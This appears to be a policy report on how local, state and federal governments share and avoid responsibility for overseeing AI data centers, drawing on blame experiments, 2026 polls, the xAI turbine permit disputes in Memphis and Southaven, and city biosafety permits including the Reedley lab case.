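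Schonhage, Baekgaard and Geys (2024), in *The politics of distributing blame and credit*, studied how 1,073 local politicians in Norway assigned responsibility for primary education results. The politicians held school staff mainly responsible whether results were good or bad, but they were keen to attribute poor results to higher levels of government, especially those run by other parties.

A government may also avoid some blame by delegating a task to a lower level of government. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, describes earlier experiments in which one person could have another divide money unfairly. Observers shifted blame to the second person even when that person had no real choice. Hill cautions that these games measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, since people may not consider an unequal division wrong. If the result applies to governments, a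 state that made a county oversee an AI site but gave it no power to stop anything might still escape some of the blame.

Reminding officials that they are accountable may not help once the harm has happened. Van der Voet and Rimkutė had some councillors write about their duty to explain themselves, using Bovens's definition of accountability, before showing them the figures. These councillors did not assign more responsibility to their own municipality. The researchers draw on a psychological theory that people think more carefully if they expect to justify a future decision, but become defensive if questioned after a bad result. This is another reason to question officials about their preparations before an AI incident happens.

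The experiments also refine the volunteer's dilemma, in which avoiding blame is part of what a government gains by acting. Sharing responsibility may reduce blame more for some governments than for others. An official loses the least support when another party controls the other level of government, because supporters can blame someone else. The United States had that arrangement in 2026, with a Republican president and a Democratic legislature in California.

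### Which level Americans want to regulate AI

Three polls in 2026 asked Americans how to divide responsibility for AI. The first was part of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll of registered voters. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed likely voters through opt-in online panels for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

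| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March, 1,330 adults | Whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating" AI | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Fox News, May, registered voters | Who should have "a great deal of responsibility", with more than one answer possible | Tech industry 54%, federal 51%, states 39% |
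| AI Policy Institute, June, 1,007 likely voters | Which arrangement comes closest to their view | States may act until Congress does 50%, states set their own rules indefinitely 20%, bar states from regulating 16%, not sure 14% |

The results are compatible, since many people seem to want the federal government to lead without stopping the states from acting in the meantime. The Annenberg question makes support for the states look weak because it forces a choice between the two levels, though a third of people were still unsure. None of the questions offered local government as an answer.

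Views of the federal government also depend on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the US government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation by October, up from 60% in December 2025. Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. Such experts have no legal power of their own, and voters cannot remove them.

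Pollsters have mostly asked whether people want a data center nearby, not who should decide. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to new data centers "in your area" rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in the summer. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% preferred a local ban when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative came with rules for the AI systems inside, including protections against extreme risks and retraining for workers. Because the rules came as a package, it is unclear which part persuaded people. Many voters' views of a local data center seem to depend on rules that a county board mostly has no authority to make.

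### Blame for a risk that has not yet caused harm

All these experiments concern failures that had already happened or that respondents had just read were happening. Van der Voet and Rimkutė describe two conditions for blame: a loss that someone might have avoided, and a belief that a particular actor caused it by acting or failing to act. A dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone does not meet the first condition. Passengers notice when a train is late, but people outside the developer may be unable to tell that a model can help make a pathogen.

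A disaster can also weaken the partisan habits that the experiments found. UNC Charlotte's *Katrina Anniversary Offers Occasion to Consider Media Impact* (2015) describes research by Atkeson and Maestas, who argue that the shock of Katrina made people willing to look critically even at their own party's leaders. A risk that has only been described in a technical report is unlikely to have that effect.

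Job descriptions also cannot correct people's judgements when no official has the relevant duty. Malhotra and Kuo could tell respondents which posts the seven officials held. But if no law makes any official responsible for checking an AI model before release, even voters with the most accurate information would learn only that no one had that duty.

People can nevertheless want action before they see harm. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten US adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few think either party is better at handling AI, so partisan blame may be weaker here than it was over British health care. But 67% disapprove of President Trump's performance on the issue, which suggests many people already hold one official responsible.

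In the summer of 2026, 68% of people told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that "the government" had done too little to regulate AI. The pollsters did not specify which government they meant. A council member in a town with a proposed data center cannot avoid blame as easily, because residents know about the project and can watch the vote.

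## Data centre siting: what local, state and federal decision makers look at

A large data center usually needs other approvals besides the council vote that residents can watch. Siting covers every decision about whether and where a company may build, including those on land, electricity, water and air. Whether the officials who make these decisions could also notice a danger from the AI inside depends on what applicants must disclose and what officials may do with the information.

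### What applicants have to disclose

Zoning usually comes first. If local rules already allow data centers on a piece of land, the developer may need little more than a building permit. Otherwise it must ask the local council to rezone the land, or apply for a conditional use permit, which lets officials approve a single project and attach conditions. The American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World* noted in October 2025 that most local governments have broad authority over data centers on private land, but that relatively few zoning codes mention them.

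Fairfax County, Virginia, requires a discretionary permit for data centers above 40,000 square feet in commercial districts and 80,000 in industrial ones. The county also bars new data centers within 200 feet of residential areas and requires a noise study from every applicant. Atlanta requires applicants for discretionary permits to submit plans for water conservation and energy consumption.

Local governments can also make a developer pay in advance for a problem that might come years later. Ferndale, Washington, requires anyone who builds a large single-purpose store to plan for its reuse or post a bond worth 150% of the estimated demolition cost. The planning association suggests a similar rule for data centers that might stand empty if the AI boom ends.

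Many developers also apply for tax breaks. Thirty-eight states offer data centers tax incentives, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Officials usually weigh the lost revenue against promised investment and jobs. The article cites a Brookings Institution report that found data centers create fewer local jobs than many supporters claim, though the number varies widely by type of data center.

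The electricity supplier must know how much power the site will draw. In some states, an energy commission decides where large consumers may connect to the grid, so it has considerable influence over where companies build. A developer can avoid waiting for a connection by generating its own electricity, usually with gas turbines, and the air permit then becomes one of the main checks on the project.

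Congress divided air regulation between the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states. The EPA sets limits for the main pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan to meet them. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, explains in a court brief that these federal requirements are minimums and that state plans become enforceable under federal law once the EPA approves them.

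The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, describes Mississippi's air permit process. In areas that meet federal air standards, a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant per year needs a permit before construction. The applicant must state its expected emission rate, and the state's permit board either makes that rate a legal limit or sets a stricter one. The applicant must also use modelling to show that the plant will not push pollution above federal standards, and must install the best available pollution controls. Residents can read the application and comment on it.

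Water is mostly a local matter, although state rules may apply. Most data centres use thousands of gallons a day for cooling, so officials want to know how much water a site needs and where it will come from.

The federal government is less involved in decisions about sites on private land. Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in 2025, speeds up federal environmental reviews and permits for large AI data centers and the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. It also encourages construction on federal land and directs agencies to support AI projects financially. The order does not override local zoning.

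| Approval | Who usually decides | Main information required | What it reveals about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning or conditional use | City or county | Size, use, noise, distance from homes | That the building will hold computers, if the description is candid |
| Tax incentive | State or local government | Investment and jobs | The cost of the project |
| Grid connection | Utility, sometimes a state commission | Electricity demand | A rough upper limit on computing power |
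| Air permit | State or local air agency, under EPA standards | Generators and their emissions | How much power the site can produce itself |
| Water | Local utility or government, sometimes the state | Amount and source | Roughly how much cooling the site needs |
| Federal land or permit | Federal agencies | Mostly environmental effects | Little beyond the size of the project |

None of these requirements means an applicant must say who will train which model at the site, or how the company will protect the model's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. Fairfax County's definition of a data center mentions "enhanced security features" as typical equipment, but the county's main requirements concern size, distance and noise.

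### Code names and confidentiality

Officials may not know that an application is for a data center. In May 2026 Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, published advice to help local governments recognise one. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) lists signs including vague descriptions such as "light industrial" or "technology park", large plots of land, and high electricity and water use. The applicant may also be a limited liability company whose name does not reveal who is behind it.

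Developers have ordinary reasons for using a separate company. It limits the parent company's liability, and it can hide the buyer's identity from landowners who might otherwise raise their prices. But it also makes it harder for a planning board to check a developer's record elsewhere. xAI used an affiliate called CTC Property in Memphis and a subsidiary called MZX Tech in Mississippi.

Developers also ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to share what they learn about a project. These agreements can give a mayor more information but make the mayor less answerable, because the council and the public cannot ask about a plan they have never heard of. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and both candidates in Wisconsin's 2026 election for governor have supported safeguards such as banning these agreements. Salon's 2026 commentary *“Local control” of data centers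 is a Big Tech con* dismisses such bans as "procedural theatre", because a town that needs money may accept the same bad deal in public.

A ban would still let residents and neighbouring governments object before a vote, but it would do little about AI risk unless the developer had told officials something about its models that they could disclose.

### Moratoriums and state overrides

Local resistance grew quickly. Local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion worth of data centre projects in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review. In mid-2025, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had cited $64 billion for the previous two years. Both totals combine cancelled and delayed projects, so they measure how much investment opponents disrupted rather than how much they prevented.

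*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Most of these moratoriums were meant to give officials time to write standards. A May 2026 Gallup poll, cited in the National Association of Counties' *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans did not want a data center built near them.

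Local officials sometimes back data centers despite public opposition. In spring 2026, the Box Elder County commission in Utah voted unanimously to advance a data center project covering 40,000 acres, more than twice the area of Manhattan, despite local protests. Officials cited economic and national security benefits. In August, the city council of Marietta, Georgia, voted five to two to approve a much smaller data center. Salon reports that the city had passed a six-month moratorium earlier in the year, but councillors said it did not cover this application because it was submitted beforehand.

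New York was the first state to pause large data centers statewide. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order suspending permits for up to a year for sites that draw 50 megawatts or more. The state is meant to use the pause to write rules that protect electricity customers, the environment, the grid and local communities. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium bill, but said she would have signed it if it had exempted an already approved project.

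Other states have limited what local governments may do. West Virginia prohibits counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way". Its legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. Others have set shorter deadlines for local permits or narrowed the grounds for refusing them, much as Congress did for radio masts.

A county may have little authority even without a new state law. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a rural county has few ways to refuse a large building. *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) reports that legal challenges from developers have made it difficult for communities there to slow construction. Texas cities have zoning power, so a developer may face much weaker local review just outside a city's boundary.

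The federal government has mostly encouraged construction. The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws exempted data center rules from the national law it proposed, so conflicts over these rules are still mainly between states and their own local governments. The state usually wins because it can change or withdraw the powers it gives local governments, as the Supreme Court held in the Pittsburgh merger case in 1907.

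### Memphis: a county, a utility and an uncertain exemption

xAI's data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, show how these approvals work for a frontier developer. The first, Colossus 1, occupies a disused Electrolux factory in the southwest of the city. According to Salon, the Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce and the mayor's office used a loophole in 2024 to avoid the city council's normal rezoning and hearing process. Residents of the mostly Black, working-class area learned of the project when the chamber announced it at a press conference.

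The local grid could not supply the site fast enough, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reports that more than 30 temporary turbines helped power the site under a 364-day exemption before the company had an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits in Memphis, accepted the company's view that these turbines did not need one.

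In a letter of May 29, 2025, the civil rights organisation NAACP demanded an emergency shutdown and criticised the health department and the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. According to the Tri-State Defender, the utility answered that it had no authority over turbine permits and had to serve any customer in its territory. The utility could see how much electricity xAI wanted from the grid but, by its own account, could not act on the pollution.

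On July 2, 2025, the health department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines with pollution controls. Their exhaust was to contain two parts per million of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, compared with a federal limit of 25. Two weeks later, the Southern Environmental Law Center filed an appeal on behalf of the NAACP and another group, Young, Gifted & Green. The NAACP (2025) said the appeal challenged both the permit and the department's decisions about the earlier, unpermitted turbines.

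The county's Air Pollution Control Board, appointed by the mayors of Memphis and Shelby County, heard the appeal on December 15. The health department's lawyer said the EPA had told the department that temporary turbines did not need permits. xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud". The company had removed its temporary turbines by then, which counted in its favour. After a seven-hour hearing, the board dismissed the appeal six to one.

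The opponents complained that the board had never ruled on what the law required. Their lawyer, Amanda Garcia, told the Memphis Flyer that the board's role was to hold the health department accountable for applying the law as written. When the TV station WREG asked the department about the permit decision, the department replied that the board had made the decision and operated independently.

The department relied on the EPA to justify its policy and referred questions about the outcome to the board. Each statement may have been accurate, but together they left residents with no official who would take responsibility for the decision and defend it. This is the problem of many hands that Bovens describes.

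A month after the hearing, the EPA published a new rule for gas turbines. *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that one provision seemed to support the environmental groups' position against xAI. The rule set standards for temporary turbines within the regulations for stationary sources, and a turbine that stays in place for more than 24 months does not count as temporary, according to an EPA (2026) fact sheet.

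The rule also exempted portable turbines that qualify as "nonroad engines", a category for mobile equipment. But no company could use the exemption until the EPA had written separate standards for such turbines, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. Trinity had also been reporting the number of xAI's turbines to the state of Mississippi.

### Southaven: the same question across the state line

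By the time of the Memphis hearing, xAI had installed turbines a few miles south, in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply its second data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi's air regulator oversees the turbines, although the data center is in Memphis.

On July 25, 2025, an xAI executive, Brent Mayo, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plans for turbines. Four days later the department replied that they would be exempt from permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. The plaintiffs in the later lawsuit point out that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

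The department knew about the plant's growth as it happened. Emails attached to the NAACP's complaint show that Trinity Consultants reported three turbines on site in August, plans for 18 in September, and plans for nine more in December. The 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimates they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the threshold for a major-source permit.

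The state knew how many turbines there were, but not what they emitted. Because of the exemption, nobody was officially tracking the plant's toxic releases, according to a Mississippi Today article republished in Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with ‘dread’* (2026). Thermal images that opponents collected from an aircraft showed at least nine turbines running on October 31, 2025.

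xAI also applied to install 41 permanent turbines. On December 22 a state official sent the EPA a draft permit and wrote that senior managers wanted it open for public comment by January 15. The EPA had about two weeks to comment, over the holidays. An EPA employee later referred in an email to a "rush to get this permit finalized". The state replied that the email to the EPA was about scheduling, and that publication depended on the technical review.

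The state's permit board approved the turbines unanimously on March 10, 2026. It met in Jackson, about three hours' drive from Southaven, on the morning of a primary election. The state had announced the hearing five days before. At an earlier meeting in Southaven, dozens of people had spoken against the permit and none in favour. State agencies appoint the board's members, so Southaven's voters could not remove them directly.

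People in Memphis had even less influence over the decision, although the pollution crosses the state line. When the groups appealed against the permit in April, LaTricea Adams of Young, Gifted & Green said that "Memphis shares the same skies" but had no say in the decision (NAACP, 2026). This is the kind of spillover Oates warns about in his guideline, and federal air standards exist partly to control it. The Mississippi regulator said that its own modelling and the EPA's showed the area would still meet those standards.

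### Who could enforce the law

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter unless the state or the EPA is already pursuing the violation in court. In February 2026, the NAACP notified xAI, Mississippi and the EPA that it intended to sue over the unpermitted turbines, and it sued on April 14. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

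By June, xAI had 57 turbines in Southaven, up from 18 the previous summer, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, later estimated that the turbines could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

On June 15 the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce the law. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) cites a Harvard Law School programme that knew of no earlier case in which the federal government had asked a court to dismiss a private Clean Air Act suit on that ground. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supported federal intervention, citing "vital state and national interests". *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026)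 reported that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined the request in July.

The federal and state governments presented their position as a defence of federalism, arguing that citizens should not use the courts to undermine cooperation between the two levels (Miller, 2026, *DOJ, Mississippi recast xAI pollution suit as fight over citizen enforcement*). If the court had accepted this argument, residents could not have enforced the permit rule without the federal executive's approval.

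Judge Debra Brown rejected the federal request on October 19. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that lets the government end a citizen's suit on its own authority (quoted in Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). The Justice Department persisted with a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government can end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

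On October 30 the judge also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that Mississippi had told xAI otherwise, but the state's opinion did not bind the court. She also confirmed that the NAACP has standing, or the right to bring the case (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). The case continues, and the court has not yet imposed any penalty.

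Mississippi knew about the turbines from the start, and both the state and the EPA could have required permits. A single government with sole authority probably would not have acted sooner, since the governor and the federal administration were on the same side. The permit question stayed open because Congress had created a separate route to federal court for cases that regulators leave alone. The opponents also had aerial images and did not rely only on what the company told the state. Overlapping oversight is useful because it provides independent powers and sources of information like these.

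The Memphis case better supports the argument that divided authority weakens accountability. The county could cite informal EPA advice, which the agency's rule seemed to contradict a month later. A county with sole responsibility would have had to defend its own reading of the law, though it might have reached the same conclusion.

### How AI entered the Southaven case

Officials and the company often discussed AI, but mostly as a reason to approve the power plant. At the March hearing, Mayo thanked Mississippi's regulator for helping xAI "lead the global AI race". The board was told that approval would "unlock the power needed for the next era of AI innovation" (Mississippi Free Press, 2026). The Justice Department argued that the plant was needed to power an AI data center, according to the Daily Herald's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*.

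The litigation produced the most specific information about how anyone used the models. On October 12, 2026, more than a year after the first turbines arrived, xAI told a federal appeals court that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes the brief, which supported a federal request to pause the NAACP's case. xAI volunteered the fact because it helped the company's argument, and would have had no such reason to disclose an unfavourable safety test.

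The case therefore brought AI's benefits into the argument over air permits without requiring anyone to examine AI's risks. A permit board that hears only about the benefits may give them too much weight.

### The dispute over local control

Data & Society, a research institute, favours a strong local role. *Pennsylvania's Power*, by Sum and Woluchem, examines state bills that would speed up data centre development and argues that bypassing local governments harms communities and weakens public oversight. It calls for statewide infrastructure plans that still let municipalities and residents influence what happens where they live.

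*No Buildout for Billionaires*, Local Progress' guide for local elected officials, recommends banning data centers where the law and local politics permit, and otherwise pausing approvals for at least a year. It refers readers to a policy toolkit for local officials published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

The most practical argument for local control is that residents know about noise, traffic and wells, and can vote out officials who ignore their concerns. A state board in a distant capital may lack both that knowledge and the incentive to act on it. Southaven's residents, for example, had to travel for hours to reach officials they could not vote out.

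Supporters of state preemption answer that a county may refuse a project that would benefit the whole state through jobs, tax revenue or stronger national industry. A developer that has to satisfy hundreds of local rules will also build more slowly. Local Progress itself acknowledges that a data center in one town can strain a water supply or grid shared with its neighbors. It recommends regional cooperation, but the same fact could justify letting the state decide.

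Salon makes the opposite criticism of local control, arguing that it favours the companies. Federal aid supplied roughly 15% to 25% of municipal revenue in the late 1970s but only about 3% by the 2000s, so towns compete for whatever tax revenue they can attract. In Fort Worth, Texas, the mayor and eight council members accepted a combined $46,000 in campaign contributions from the head of a company developing a data centre there, and later advanced its approvals. The contributions do not prove that the officials would have voted differently without them.

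Unlike Salon, Aton suggests that local decision-making helps opponents, who have a better chance of influencing a city or county than a statehouse, while companies find it complicated to lobby hundreds of local governments. The $156 billion estimate supports Aton's account, and the approvals in Marietta and Box Elder support Salon's. Both accounts can be true because a developer needs only one willing community. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so even many refusals may only delay or move a data center.

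Moving a data center to another state spares the first county's residents the noise but leaves them exposed to the danger from the model. A local ban would reduce that danger only if enough places adopted bans to slow training or make it much more expensive. A state that preempts local siting decisions may still consider only the physical effects that the county did, so preemption would not by itself address the danger either.

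### Could siting officials see a risk from AI?

Electricity demand is the most useful clue decision makers receive, and it allows a rough estimate of a site's computing capacity. Suppose each AI chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. These figures are plausible for chips from 2023, and newer ones do more with the same power. A 50-megawatt site, the smallest that New York's pause covers, could run about 36,000 such chips, which together would perform 10^26 operations in about 81 days. California's frontier AI law starts to apply at that amount of training compute. With the 495 megawatts that the NAACP attributes to the Southaven turbines, reaching it would take about eight days.

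A planning officer who learns that a building will use 50 megawatts knows that it could be large enough to train a frontier model, but not whether it will do so. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or serve another business, and a developer can split a training run among several sites. The officer also cannot tell from electricity demand whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because two models trained with the same computing power may have very different abilities and safeguards.

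Siting bodies also decide before anyone can test the models that will run in the building. An air regulator can use the type of turbine and its expected hours of use to predict emissions, but nobody can predict a future model's abilities nearly as well from building plans. A permit could require later reports, but the body that issued it would then need staff who could understand them.

Security is better suited to a siting review because it depends partly on the building. Officials could ask who may enter the computer halls and whether an independent expert has tested how well the model weights are protected. But local permit files are often public, and detailed answers would help thieves. A county could instead require confirmation that a qualified state or federal agency, if one existed, had reviewed the security plan.

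Officials can use a moratorium to add questions about who will operate the computers and whether frontier models will be trained on them. Asking would take little effort, and a county could pass the answers to a state agency even if it could not act on them itself. Jackson and Bernard draw on 17 guides to data center policy, and *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026) provides another checklist.

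Local governments would find it legally harder to refuse a permit because of a developer's answers, since their authority mostly covers land and buildings. The 38 states with tax incentives have a simpler option. They could make disclosure or a security review a condition of the tax break, which companies have no general right to receive. Developers could avoid the condition by giving up the tax break, and states that compete for projects may be reluctant to impose one.

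Federal air regulators also focus on the power supply. The EPA has a team for data centers, and its web page directs developers to the rules for turbines and engines. The executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025 had required companies to report large computing clusters to the federal government. Those reports would have given another agency some of the information that siting bodies do not collect.

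The Atlantic Council has proposed a federal AI Data Center Monitoring Initiative within the Department of Energy. It would combine existing data with the help of other federal agencies and state energy offices. It would also develop measures of data centres' effects on communities, health and competition, and track how fully companies expect to use their AI infrastructure. Companies that receive federal or state incentives, including leases of federal land, would have to report to it.

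The Atlantic Council's proposed initiative is mainly meant to prevent states and companies from building more data centers than they need. It could be extended to record who operates each large site and whether they train frontier models there, which would bring together information from thousands of separate local files. The Atlantic Council specifies that the initiative should have no regulatory function, so another authority would have to act on any danger it found.

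## Laboratory permits and the Reedley case

A laboratory that handles dangerous microbes can look as ordinary from the street as a data center, and the gravest danger from either depends on the work done inside. Some American cities ask laboratories about that work before it starts. Federal rules cover the most dangerous microbes and institutions that take federal research money, but they leave out many private laboratories. In December 2022, a city employee in Reedley, California, found one such private laboratory by chance.

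### Federal rules and the laboratories they miss

No single federal law governs laboratory safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes a mixture of law, guidance and self-regulation, much of it written in response to particular events.

Biologists describe containment on a four-step scale of biosafety levels (BSL). At BSL-1, people work, often on an open bench, with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. BSL-4 is for often deadly microbes that have no vaccine or treatment. Each institution chooses the level for its own projects.

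The biosafety levels are only recommendations. In CalMatters' *How California can improve safety and transparency of privately run bio labs*, Allison Berke, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, points out that a laboratory can legally work with some level 3 microbes without taking level 3 precautions. Nobody knows how many do this, because laboratories do not generally have to report their work to a state or federal regulator.

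The select agent rules are the main exception. They apply to a list of microbes and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Anyone who holds a listed agent, regardless of who funds the work, must register and accept background checks, inspections and federal review of certain experiments. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities, of which 22% were commercial or private. It conducted 196 inspections and denied 18 people access. The rules let a federal authority monitor and control work with these agents, but the list is short and does not include HIV or the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

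The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, uses its grants to enforce its guidelines on research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material, and synthetic DNA. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an organisation that receives NIH support for such research must follow the guidelines in all its projects of this kind, including those with private funding. A committee within the organisation reviews the experiments, and since June 2025 the organisation has had to publish the committee's minutes. An organisation that breaks the rules can lose its grants, but NIH can't use this penalty against a company that takes no NIH money.

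The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) has a similar limit. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a microbe more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also report any such work they do with other funds. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, although refusing may count against them if they apply for funding later.

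According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump's 2025 executive order directed the White House science office to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. However, the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take an act of Congress.

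Responsibility is also divided within the federal government. After safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that no federal body was responsible for planning and overseeing high-containment laboratories as a whole (Safety+Health, *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*).

### Cities that license laboratories

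Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, began regulating recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when scientists were debating whether the technique was safe. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules went beyond the NIH's, for example by requiring safety training and putting laboratory technicians on review committees. The city extended its rules in 1981 as biotechnology companies began to arrive. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that the extension was aimed mainly at private manufacturers. One of them, Biogen, had said it would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines.

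The current ordinance, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), makes the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city who uses recombinant DNA, including companies without federal grants. If the NIH abolished its guidelines, the last version would remain in force in Cambridge. The ordinance bans BSL-4 work on recombinant DNA. Each violation carries a fine of $300 a day, and the health commissioner can close a laboratory before holding a hearing if a violation poses an immediate and severe threat to the public.

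The Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Policies and Procedures* (2017) requires permit applicants to give the city a summary of the proposed work and its biosafety level, a floor plan, a waste plan and a procedure for accidents that expose employees or neighbours. Committee members visit the laboratory before work begins. The laboratory must give 30 days' notice before it starts any BSL-3 work or uses a select agent, and must submit yearly summaries of the projects that its internal safety committee has reviewed. Two people from the surrounding community, with no financial tie to the laboratory, sit on that internal committee.

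Applicants may black out confidential details in the public file. If the city's committee needs those details to judge the application, it discusses them in private. The officials who decide can therefore see more than the public. Community members within the laboratory provide a further check.

Boston requires annual permits for laboratories at BSL-3 and above, and for recombinant DNA work at BSL-2 and above, according to the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Safety*. The commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2006, amended 2019) also require city approval for each new BSL-3 or BSL-4 project. Inspectors may arrive without notice. Two community representatives sit on each laboratory's safety committee, and the city must approve one of them.

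Boston also bans research on high-risk microbes if it is classified or otherwise kept secret from the commission. A laboratory that withholds information on these grounds loses its permit and must close. By contrast, officials who sign nondisclosure agreements for data centers promise not to discuss a project in order to learn about it.

In June 2023 the council of San Carlos, a small city south of San Francisco with a growing biotechnology district, voted three to two to prohibit BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the city's eastern industrial area. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that members of the majority were worried about nearby homes and the staff time that oversight would take. Ron Collins, who voted against the ban, said neighbouring cities could still allow the same laboratories.

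The council had considered permits for BSL-3 laboratories. According to Berke's CalMatters commentary, members doubted that the city could evaluate new, highly technical research, so they chose the easier option of banning it. A lack of expertise can therefore make a government too strict as well as too lax.

| Rule | Who must comply | What the authority learns | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
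| Select agent rules | Anyone who holds a listed microbe or toxin | Who has it, and where | Legal penalties and loss of registration |
| NIH guidelines | Organisations with NIH support for recombinant or synthetic DNA research | Who reviews the experiments, and what they decide | Loss of grants |
| July 2026 policy | Institutions with federal life sciences funding | Work that could make a microbe more dangerous | Loss of federal funding, for up to five years |
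| Cambridge permit | Anyone who uses recombinant DNA or high-risk microbes | The work, the layout, the waste plan and yearly project summaries | Fines and closure |
| Boston permit | BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and recombinant DNA work from BSL-2 up | Each new high-containment project, and accidents | Suspension and closure |
| San Carlos ban | BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the industrial area | Little about the laboratories it still allows | Prohibition |

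City permits add to federal oversight mainly by informing officials about privately funded laboratories whose microbes are not on the federal list. In Cambridge, an official can find out that a company is working with tuberculosis bacteria, on which floor, and how it disposes of the waste. Federal agencies might not know any of this. But city officials learn only about laboratories that apply for a permit or that an inspector happens to find.

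### A garden hose in Reedley

Reedley is a farming town of about 26,000 people in California's Central Valley. In December 2022, its code enforcement officer, Jesalyn Harper, saw a garden hose coming out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to have been empty for more than a decade. *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, published in November 2023 by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is the fullest account of what followed.

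The people inside let Harper in, and she found workers in lab coats, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. Some labels were in Mandarin or in code, but she recognised "HIV" on others. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen and a fugitive from Canada who called himself David He. His companies sold COVID-19 tests and had moved to Reedley from a similar illegal site in Fresno after a fire and a threat of eviction.

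Harper referred the matter to Fresno County and the FBI. According to local officials, the FBI told her about two months later that it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction in the building. That may have been correct, but the city could not tell from it whether the vials were safe.

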